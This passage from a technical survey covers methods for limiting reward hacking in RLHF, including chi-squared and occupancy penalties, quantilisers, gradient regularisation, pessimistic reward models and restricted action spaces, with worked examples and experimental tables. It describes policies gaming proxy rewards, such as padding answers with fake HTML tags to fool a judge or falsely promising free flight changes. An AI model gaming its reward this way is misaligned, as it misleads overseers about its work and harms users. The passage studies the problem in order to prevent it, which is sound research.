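$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\text{sd}_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\text{sd}_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

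Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. We can prove the bound by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The rescaled proxy minus $r$ times the rescaled true reward then has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference to another policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives the bound.

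The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \text{sd}_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If the proxy in the earlier example with a good answer, a mediocre one and a rare exploit is right about everything except the exploit, whose true reward is 0, the correlation is 0.92 and $\lambda$ is about 0.10. The table compares the resulting policy with two of the earlier KL-penalised policies.

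| Policy | Exploit | KL | Chi-squared | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, beta = 2 | 1.0% | 0.04 | 0.95 | +0.0207 | +0.0211 |
| KL penalty, beta = 1 | 49.0% | 3.84 | 2,403 | −0.366 | −0.364 |
| Chi-squared penalty, $\lambda$ = 0.10 | 1.7% | 0.57 | 3.5 | +0.167 | +0.183 |

The chi-squared policy gives the good answer 98.3% of the time, whereas with the KL penalty no value of beta could raise this above about 65.4%. The KL penalty on a response grows with the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. For a response that has become 1,000 times more probable, the penalties are 6.9 and 999. The chi-squared penalty can therefore be small for modest changes and still deter a large move towards a rare response. It also closes the loophole in the Pareto example, where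 raising the threshold achieved the same gain with less KL divergence, because all three policies in that table have a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

The right coefficient depends on the exploit. At $\lambda = 0.08$, the best policy in this example always gives the exploit. Calculating $\lambda$ requires $r$, which a team would have to estimate by measuring the true reward on samples from the reference. A set of 1,000 samples would probably miss the exploit. The two rewards would then agree perfectly on the sample, the estimate of $r$ would be 1, and the formula would give no penalty.

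The guarantee can also be too cautious to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are environments in which some policy improves on the reference under both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Maximising the bound would still avoid reward hacking there, because the policy could stay at the reference. The bound also covers only policies that do things the reference has some probability of doing, so it gives no guarantee for new behaviour, even when that behaviour is good.

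### Where the actions lead

RLHF normally penalises the divergence between action distributions, averaged over the states that the policy visits. For a chatbot that answers one prompt, this is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. For an agent that acts repeatedly, a small divergence between action distributions can accompany a large change in the states it visits. Suppose that at each step the reference has a 0.1% chance of entering a state it can never leave, and training raises this to 2%. The KL divergence at each such step is only 0.04 nats, but over 100 steps the chance of getting stuck rises from 10% to 87%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based on action distributions can support a lower bound like theirs.

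Occupancy measures have no closed form in a complex environment. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, and they used this estimate to calculate the penalty. They alternated between updating the discriminator and the policy.

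They tested the method in five environments where optimising the proxy causes reward hacking:

- In *traffic control*, a few autonomous cars regulate a stream of human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is lower total commuting time. The unpenalised cars block a motorway on-ramp, which speeds up everyone already on the motorway.
- In *pandemic mitigation*, the policy sets lockdown rules. The proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
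- In *glucose monitoring*, the policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is their health, but the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- In *RLHF*, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- In a *gridworld*, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

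The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
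| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states only | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states only | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward (not possible in practice) | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

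Penalising the divergence over states and actions beat penalising actions alone in all four environments where the two differ. The benefit was clearest in the glucose environment, where the action penalties did slightly worse than the reference, while the best occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. In the pandemic simulation, every penalty achieved less than a quarter of the possible improvement.

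The case for replacing KL with chi-squared in RLHF is weaker because the scores were close, at 16.94 and 16.81, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.07 and 0.27. The researchers also selected each coefficient by its true reward, which developers usually can't do. But they report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, which would help a team that has to guess the coefficient.

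### Capping the probability ratio

A simpler safeguard limits how many times more probable any response may become, a quantity sometimes loosely called the odds ratio. If $\pi(y) \le c\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for every response, then for any cost that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{cost}] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\text{cost}(y) \;\le\; c\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\text{cost}(y) = c\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\text{cost}].$$

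If the policy's probability for any response is capped at 10 times the reference's, a harmful response that the reference gives once in 10,000 prompts can appear at most once in 1,000. This bound doesn't depend on the reward model's errors, so it holds even if those errors are heavy-tailed. A cap of $c$ also limits the chi-squared divergence to $c-1$ and the KL divergence to $\log c$.

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser*, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), applies such a cap. Her motivating example was an agent told to make money on the stock market and given no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantiliser ranks the reference's responses by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighted by their reference probabilities. No response becomes more than $1/q$ times as probable, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the reference's.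 In the three-response example, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ gives the good answer 99.9% of the time and the exploit 0.1%. With $q = 0.001$, it gives the exploit 10% of the time.

A team can approximate this without reinforcement learning by sampling 1,000 responses and picking one at random from the 100 with the highest scores. Best-of-$n$ sampling also has a cap. It can return a response only if that response is among the $n$ samples, so no response becomes more than $n$ times as probable.

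*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) extends the idea to agents that move between states, some of which display a false reward. Suppose that 100 states display a reward of at least 0.9, but five of them are corrupt and have a true reward of 0. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random and stays there earns a true reward of at least $0.95 \times 0.9$, or about 0.86, on average. An agent that seeks the highest displayed reward may settle in a corrupt state and earn nothing. The guarantee is weaker in environments where the agent can't earn rewards by staying put, because it spends much of its time travelling between high-reward states.

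All of these guarantees depend on the reference. If the reference already causes serious harm on average, a cap of 10 still allows ten times that harm. A cap also limits improvement, since an excellent answer that the reference gives once in a million prompts can appear at most once in 100,000 under a cap of 10. And the cap has to cover an agent's whole sequence of actions, because if each of ten decisions has its own cap of 10, a harmful sequence can become $10^{10}$ times more probable.

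### Avoiding sharp peaks

A policy can also move far from the reference without harm if training keeps it where the reward model is accurate. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues try to do this by penalising the size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the average proxy reward changes as the policy's weights change. The penalty steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change to the weights would greatly reduce the proxy reward.

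Their argument assumes that the true reward varies smoothly, so that two similar responses deserve similar scores. If the proxy gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Suppose that a fraction $P$ of the pairs sampled from the policy are similar responses whose proxy rewards differ by more than $G$, although their true rewards differ by at most $\ell$, which is smaller than $G$. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, the proxy's average loss on the policy's responses exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

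$$2\,\big(\sigma(G)-\sigma(\ell)\big)^2\,P.$$

If $G$ is 2, $\ell$ is 0.5 and one pair in ten is of this kind, the excess is at least 0.013. Such pairs are rarer at a flatter peak, which reduces this source of error.

The proof that connects flatness in the weights with flatness in the rewards assumes that actions are points in a continuous space and that the policy draws them from a normal distribution around a mean. This describes a robot's motor commands better than it describes text. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that distance between responses is hard to define, and suggest measuring it by meaning. If it were measured by wording, the airline assistant's "can be changed" and "cannot be changed" would be close together but have very different true rewards, so a correct reward model would look sharp. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method may favour peaks that are flat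 but wrong. A general bias towards long answers could plausibly produce such a peak.

They first tested the idea with *reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference model. The gradient jumped after each reset and shrank again once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the peak became flatter and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. This suggests continuing to train for a while after the reward stops rising. The table gives the policies' win rates against reference summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model serving as the true reward.

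| Model | Supervised only | GRPO with a fixed KL penalty | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Explicit gradient regularisation gives more direct control. The algorithm computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two to estimate how to make the gradient smaller. In one set-up, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

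GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and judged the results for general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the win rate was 44.2% without regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation had a smaller advantage over KL with the 0.5B model (18.5% against 16.9%) and the 1.5B model (29.2% against 27.6%). In repeat runs of the 1.5B experiment, gradient regularisation helped most when the reward model was weak, and resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

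The researchers also trained models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using two different rewards. One was rule-based and gave credit for the correct answer and the required format. The other came from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had access to the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5 for correctness. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

| Regularisation | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
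|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, the unregularised 0.5B policy concentrated on the format, which was easier to learn than the maths. Gradient regularisation raised accuracy but made formatting slightly worse. With the judge, unregularised policies learned to add unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high scores for wrong answers. The 1.5B policy ended far below where it had started. In the 0.5B run, the gradient norm grew as this hacking began, so a rising norm may be a useful warning sign even for teams that use another method.

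### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

The methods so far accept the reward model's scores and restrict what the policy does with them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead fine-tune the reward model to distrust responses that the human comparisons don't support. Their method, PET, samples 64 responses to a prompt and picks the one that the current reward model likes best. It then lowers that response's score relative to a typical response from the reference model, while keeping the reward model accurate on the human comparisons. Repeating these steps minimises

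$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]\big) + w\cdot\text{loss}(r),$$

where the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons and $w$ sets its weight. If an overrated response gets its high score from a quirk that no comparison supports, the reward model can lower the score at no cost. If labellers consistently preferred responses like it, lowering the score would increase the loss.

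Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to compare their summaries with human ones. The table gives PPO's win rate and its KL divergence from the reference model, in nats.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9.2) | 7.2% (KL 192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (KL 11.6) | 40.8% (KL 114.0) |

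With the pessimistic reward, the unregularised policy did better than the regularised one, even though it had moved more than 100 nats from the reference, so a large divergence does not prove reward hacking. But the most relevant comparison for a developer is between 40.8% and 40.2%, where PET only matched the ordinary recipe. In direct comparisons, PET's summaries beat those of other methods between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. It had a clearer lead in writing positive film reviews, where its true reward was 98.3, against 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. In that task, the model that defined the true reward had also labelled the training data, so there were no human errors to learn.

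PET's theoretical guarantee offers little practical reassurance. It assumes that the reward model could represent the true reward exactly. With rewards between −5 and 5 and 100,000 comparisons, the guarantee at 95% confidence allows a shortfall of more than 70, although the rewards of two policies can differ by at most 10. It also covers only best-of-$n$ selection. The best of 64 samples has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 nats from the model that generated them, so the theorem doesn't explain why PPO could safely move so much further away.

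### Penalties that vary by token or during training

An ordinary penalty applies the same beta to every token. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, relax it where the reference model is unsure. They multiply each token's penalty by

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value and $k$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. If the reference is certain, the weight is 1. If it is split evenly between two tokens out of a vocabulary of 16, the fraction is 0.75, and with $k = 10$ the weight falls to 0.06.

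They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight digits. Success depended on a few critical tokens, where the model had to process an extra digit but tended to treat the number as shorter. With the standard penalty, its probability of getting these tokens right often fell back to the initial level. With the weighted penalty, the probability rose and stayed high, and overall accuracy was significantly better.

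The reward in this experiment depended only on whether the sum was correct, so the experiment didn't test whether the weighting prevents hacking of a learned reward. The weighting could make hacking easier. If the airline assistant's reference model is unsure whether to write "can" or "cannot", the weighting weakens the penalty on that choice, and a reward model that overrates friendly answers can then determine which word the assistant learns to write. Vassoyan and colleagues also note that the method doesn't deal with a reference model that is confidently wrong.

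*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with corrections that adapt to the policy. The reference model either repeats each of the policy's responses unchanged or makes minimal repairs. An added supervised loss trains the policy to write the repaired version. As the policy improves, fewer responses need repair, so the constraint relaxes automatically.

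In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and programming, the reward levelled off with a KL penalty, collapsed without a constraint and kept rising with the refiner. Ma and colleagues had deliberately raised the learning rate until training with the KL penalty started to collapse, then tuned beta to restore stability, so the comparison suited their method. A separate test used a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model that initially solved 25.2% of problems on average across four benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 29.3% and the refiner to 33.0%, but training with the refiner took 48% longer.

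The refiner prevents broken outputs better than it prevents reward hacking. The algorithm uses a correction only if its proxy reward is higher than the original response's. This filter makes sense for a program that fails its tests. But if the policy writes the friendly but false claim about free flight changes and the refiner corrects it, the correction scores lower and the algorithm discards it. The dialogue experiment measured only the proxy reward, so it could not have detected this problem.

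### What each method depends on

These experiments used different tasks, models and judges, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. It is more practical for a team to choose a method whose requirements it can meet and whose remaining errors it can catch by other means.

| Method | What it needs to know | Errors it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | How well the proxy and true reward correlate under the reference; for agents, a discriminator | Exploits too rare to affect the measured correlation |
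| Cap or quantiliser | That the reference causes little harm on average | Harm that the reference already causes, up to $1/q$ times as often |
| Gradient regularisation | That similar responses deserve similar rewards | Broad, flat biases in the reward model |
| Reference resets | When the policy has settled enough to become the new reference | The same biases, and slow drift across many resets |
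| Pessimistic reward (PET) | Comparisons that cover good responses | Mistakes that the labellers made consistently |
| Certainty-weighted KL | That the reference is unsure where it is likely to be wrong | Overrated choices at uncertain tokens |
| Online refiner | How to repair a bad response, and a reward that recognises the repair | Exploits that outscore their own corrections |

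## Narrowing the action space

The regularisers described so far let the policy write anything but penalise some outputs more than others. A developer can also rule out some outputs entirely by making the policy choose from a menu, a set of learned actions or a filtered vocabulary. A tight restriction prevents the incoherent text that first motivated KL penalties, but it can also make the KL penalty on the remaining choices so small that it has almost no effect.

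### Choice and wording

The earlier estimate of what false claims cost used a chain rule from Mu and colleagues. For responses $y$ and semantic actions $a$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(a)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid a)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid a)\big).$$

The probability of a response is the probability of its action times the probability of its wording given that action, so the logarithm of the ratio between policy and reference is the sum of one term for the action and one for the wording given the action.

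Suppose the airline assistant's reference model gives the two true statements of the fare rule, A and B, with probability 0.45 each, and the false promise C with probability 0.1. After training, the policy gives A with probability 0.7, C with probability 0.3, and never B. The divergence over responses is 0.64 nats. Only 0.15 nats come from the change in action, which is the harmful part. The other 0.49 come from dropping B's wording, which makes no difference to the customer.

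If the reward and what follows depend only on the action, the best penalised policy keeps the reference's wording, so the second term of the KL penalty is zero. Mu and colleagues list cases where this condition fails, including rewards that depend on particular tokens and discounts that depend on length. It usually fails in RLHF on free text too, because the reward model reads the whole response. A policy can then raise its score through flattery, padding or false confidence while taking the same action as before. The second term discourages this.

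A menu with one token per option, as in Mu and colleagues' web-browsing tasks, removes the second term because each action has only one wording. The policy can't write nonsense or invent a persuasive argument, since the developers wrote every label. It can still choose the wrong option, and the whole KL penalty applies to that choice.

The action space also needs to account for invalid outputs. Mu and colleagues assign them to an explicit failure or recovery action. If a developer discarded them instead, a model that produced a valid choice half the time would look the same as one that always did.

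### The most a short menu can cost

If a policy always chooses action $a$, the sum in the KL divergence has a single term, $\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$. Among all policies over the same options, the divergence is largest for one that always picks the reference's least likely option. If the reference makes all $K$ options equally likely, the maximum is $\log K$.

| Equally likely options | Largest possible KL (nats) | Largest penalty at beta = 0.05 |
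|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.69 |

With ten options, a policy can put all its probability on one and incur a penalty of 0.12, while the rewards may differ by 1. If two options are equally likely, the penalty is the same whichever one becomes more probable, so even a tiny scoring error determines which one does.

The airline assistant now has three buttons. The first explains the fare rule and what the customer can still do, the second sends a link to the fare conditions, and the third offers a free change. Their reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, but the reward model overrates friendly answers and scores the three buttons 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The best penalised policy has the following probabilities.

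| | Reference | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.5 | Beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the rule | 50% | 37.0% | 24.5% | 0.1% |
| Send a link | 30% | 30.0% | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| Offer a free change | 20% | 33.0% | 48.6% | 98.9% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Average true reward | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 1.54 |

At a beta of 0.1, the policy offers a free change almost every time. Its divergence is 1.54 nats, close to this menu's maximum of $\log 5$, or 1.61. A developer used to free-form training would not find a divergence of 1.54 nats alarming.

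To overtake the first button, the third needs a proxy reward that is higher by more than $\beta\log\frac{0.5}{0.2}$, or about $0.92\beta$. In the earlier example, the rare exploit needed a proxy reward $8.7\beta$ higher than the good answer's. The penalty worked there because the reference policy almost never produced the exploit. Designers rarely put an absurd option on a menu, so the worst option is usually one that the reference policy chooses fairly often.

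A bad menu option is also easier to find during training than a rare piece of text. An option with a probability of 0.2 appears in almost every batch, so a menu policy is likely to get much closer to its optimum than a free-form policy does.

On the other hand, a short menu makes the reward much easier to check. In this example, the reward model's average error on the reference's choices is 0.6, and comparing the three scores with a human judgement of each button would expose it, whereas the free-form exploit added only 0.001 to the average error. The menu also limits how much any option's probability can grow. The free change starts at 20%, so it can become at most five times as common. The developer can also compute the KL divergence exactly by summing over the three options instead of sampling.

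So a small menu weakens the penalty as well as reducing the need for it, and correcting the reward is usually the better response to a bad option. Mu and colleagues combine the two influences on an optimal policy into one score per action:

$$F(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s),$$

where $Q$ is the action's long-term value, or simply its reward when there is only one decision. The reference therefore acts as a fixed handicap. At a beta of 0.1, the handicaps of the three buttons are 0.07, 0.12 and 0.16, which are too small to offset proxy rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Mu and colleagues prove that many combinations of reference and reward lead to the same best policy. A developer can thus get the effect of a more reluctant reference by subtracting from the reward of the third button alone, whereas a larger beta would hold back good changes too.

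Removing the third button is simpler still. With the other two at their original proportions and beta at 0.1, the policy sends a link 92% of the time, because the reward model still wrongly scores a link above an explanation. This error now does less harm. The average true reward is 0.54, compared with 0.01 with all three buttons.

The reference probabilities may also be unreliable, because they depend on how the base model completes a particular prompt and can reflect the order or labels of the options as well as their content. When Mu and colleagues varied the presentation of a menu, they had to deliberately hold the reference fixed. If the reference favours the first item on every list, a penalty towards it would preserve that bias.

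### Hand-made dialogue acts

Long before RLHF, developers of booking and information systems trained policies to choose from menus of actions. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual pipeline. One component identifies what the user wants, a second tracks the state of the conversation, a third, the policy, chooses the next action, and a fourth turns that action into a sentence. The policy's actions are *dialogue acts*, each with a type, such as informing or requesting, and a set of details, such as an area of town.

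Users of these systems read full sentences, but reinforcement learning changes only the choice of act. If the sentence generator stays fixed, the wording term in the chain rule is zero, and no penalty is needed to keep the language intelligible. The details of an act can still vary somewhat, since a restaurant's name or a departure time comes from a database with many entries.

Designers who write the list of acts by hand must foresee everything worth saying. If the airline's list contains no act for making an exception after a bereavement, training can't teach the assistant to make one. Zhao and colleagues argue that hand-made acts work only in simple domains that such a list can cover. Kwan and colleagues report the objection that writing a separate list for each domain doesn't scale.

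Limiting a policy to a list of acts also doesn't fix a flawed reward. Kwan and colleagues explain that most of these policies train against a simulated user, because conversations with real people are slow and expensive, and that differences between simulated and real users make training harder. A policy can learn to choose sensible acts in an order that earns a high reward in simulation but annoys real people.

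### Learned latent actions

Zhao and colleagues wanted the stability of a fixed set of actions without having to write the set by hand. In their system, an encoder network reads the conversation and chooses a *latent action*, a code with no predefined meaning, and a decoder network writes the reply from that code. They first train both networks on human dialogues with supervised learning, then update only the encoder with reinforcement learning. The policy therefore makes one decision per turn instead of one per word, which also makes it easier to work out which decision earned the reward.

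The best versions used ten variables with 20 possible values each, giving $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion, codes. A latent action space is therefore much larger than a typical menu, and its main protection is the fixed decoder. A policy that always picks the same code has a KL divergence from a uniform reference of $10\log 20$, or about 30 nats, per turn. The divergence over responses cannot exceed the divergence over codes, because several codes can produce the same text.

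Zhao and colleagues compared their system with one that treated each word as an action. They ran the comparison on the Deal or No Deal game and MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about trains, hotels and other services. In MultiWOZ, the model wrote replies to recorded users, and a script checked whether the replies contained the information the user had requested. The latent-action policies had no supervised updates during reinforcement learning. The table gives the results before and after reinforcement learning.

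| Task | Action | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Word | 3.75 → 7.61 | 5.23 → 8.23 |
| Negotiation | Latent code | 2.65 → 7.27 | 5.35 → 6.14 |
| MultiWOZ | Word | 61.0% → 79.1% | 3.98 → 17.11 |
| MultiWOZ | Latent code | 57.4% → 79.2% | 4.05 → 5.22 |

The word-level and latent-action policies reached similar final rewards, but the word-level policies did so by abandoning normal language. On MultiWOZ, the word-level policy wrote strings of train numbers and days, because the script only checked that they were present. Mixing in supervised updates improved its language but limited its reward. In the negotiation game, the word-level policy kept demanding the hat and the balls until the simulated partner gave in. It used only five different replies across all the test scenarios, down from 109 before training. The latent-action policy increased from 58 different replies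 to 202, and its tactics included asking what the partner wanted.

A fixed decoder protects the language only if it receives codes like those it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues also tried continuous codes, and found that reinforcement learning was unstable and often diverged. They suspect that the policy moved into regions that supervised training had never covered, where the decoder's behaviour is undefined.

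In these experiments, Zhao and colleagues used regularisation for a different purpose, to keep the encoder's choices varied. During supervised training, they added a small penalty that pulled those choices towards a uniform distribution. Without it, the discrete policy later reached a negotiation reward of only 4.23, compared with 7.27 with the penalty, because its initial choices were too narrow for it to explore. They used no KL penalty during reinforcement learning.

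All the negotiation scores came from a simulated partner, so they can't show whether the latent-action policy bargained better with people. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) reports a more demanding test of the same idea, with 400 paid-user conversations for each of several MultiWOZ systems, including two with latent actions. LAVA_kl learned with the success script as its reward. LAVA+PLAS learned from a separate model's estimate of whether a dialogue would succeed, although the researchers used the script to select its best checkpoint.

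| System | Success according to the script | Success according to users |
|---|---|---|
| LAVA_kl | 94.8% | 63.3% |
| LAVA+PLAS | 73.4% | 63.0% |
| AuGPT | 67.2% | 90.8% |

The script scored the recorded human staff at 82.3%, so LAVA_kl appeared to outperform people. LAVA_kl also led LAVA+PLAS by 21 points on the script's score, but that lead disappeared when users judged the outcome. The script pairs each new reply with the recorded user's next message, even if the two don't fit together, and a policy can exploit this with fluent replies. Latent actions kept the language readable but did not make the reward more accurate.

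AuGPT, which was trained without reinforcement learning, performed by far the best with users. This doesn't show that free text is better than latent actions, because AuGPT started from the pretrained model GPT-2 and learned from more dialogues. The other systems also relied on a separate tracker that identified the full state of the conversation only about half the time.

Learned codes can express more than hand-made dialogue acts, but only within the range of replies that the decoder learned. They are also harder to inspect. A developer can read a list of dialogue acts and delete a dangerous one, but can't tell from ten numbers between 1 and 20 what the assistant will say.

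### Vocabulary masks

A mask keeps the word-by-word policy but sets the probability of some tokens to zero at each step. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) suspected in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* that vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens were a major cause of unstable training. Their algorithm, natural language policy optimisation (NLPO), adds a learned mask to PPO. The mask comes from a copy of the policy that is refreshed every few updates. At each position, the policy may sample only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities under the copy add up to a chosen fraction, usually 0.9.

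In one experiment, GPT-2 completed film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained policies with and without the mask and with and without a KL penalty. Three people rated each of 100 samples per model for sentiment and coherence.

| Training | Classifier's score | Perplexity | Rated sentiment | Rated coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
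| KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| KL penalty and mask | 0.611 | 33.8 | 3.61 | 3.49 |
| Neither | 0.838 | 41.9 | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| Mask only | 0.858 | 41.4 | 4.41 | 3.16 |

Removing the penalty had almost the same effect with or without the mask. The policies inserted phrases such as "worth watching" regardless of the review they were completing. Human ratings of coherence fell by about 0.3, and with the mask, the number of word pairs that occurred only once in the output dropped from about 46,000 to 32,000. The raters agreed that these texts were more positive, which was the stated aim, but the texts had lost coherence and variety, which the classifier didn't measure.

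The mask failed to prevent this because, like a trust region, it limits the policy relative to a recent version of itself. As training makes certain words more common, the mask becomes less likely to exclude them. Praise is also a plausible way to continue a film review, so the mask would have allowed it from the start.

Tightening the mask had a modest effect when the penalty was in place. Reducing the permitted fraction from 0.9 to 0.1 lowered the classifier's score from 0.637 to 0.579 and left perplexity nearly unchanged. Ramamurthy and colleagues report no run with a tight mask and no penalty, so we don't know whether a tight mask could replace the penalty.

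A mask based on a fixed reference would limit the policy's divergence, but only loosely for long text. If it bans every token to which the reference gives a probability below 1%, the policy can diverge from the reference by at most $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, per token. Over the 48 tokens of these reviews, the limit is 221 nats, not far below the 250 nats at which Stiennon and colleagues' summaries had become garbled. Restricting single tokens does little to restrict the whole text, since even two permitted tokens per position allow $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion, different continuations.

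A mask removes words that are improbable under a model, and some of them may be exactly right. A customer's flight number, for example, is improbable under a model that hasn't learned to copy it. Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that a mask from a model with little knowledge of the task will eliminate the wrong tokens, and they got better results by starting from a supervised model. The KL penalty also depended on how good its reference model was at the task. On two tasks where the untrained model was poor, policies trained with the penalty learned to repeat parts of the input, and a supervised reference reduced the problem.

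They also found, especially in translation, that models needed the same sampling method in training and in use. Otherwise a policy could get high rewards in training and score badly in tests. A team that trains with a mask should therefore expect different behaviour if it removes the mask at deployment.

### Grammars

The grammars that keep an agent's commands well formed are masks that follow fixed rules. They control only the form of a command, so a well-formed shell command can still delete the wrong directory.

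Applying a grammar one token at a time can also change the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. Suppose a customer asks to change her flight, and the only valid commands are `change_seat` and `refund_ticket`. The reference model begins with "change" half the time, but then continues with "_seat" only 2% of the time, because it usually continues with "_flight". It begins with "refund" the other half of the time, and then continues with "_ticket" 98% of the time. The two valid commands therefore have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.49, so a model restricted to valid outputs should choose `change_seat` 2% of the time. But a token-by-token mask allows "change" and then forces "_seat", so the model chooses `change_seat` 50% of the time.

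When the list of commands is short, a developer can avoid this by computing the probability of each complete command and rescaling. The same rescaling matters for the KL penalty. If the reference gives valid outputs a total probability of $m$, then for any policy that produces only valid outputs,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\text{ restricted to valid outputs}) + \log\frac{1}{m}.$$

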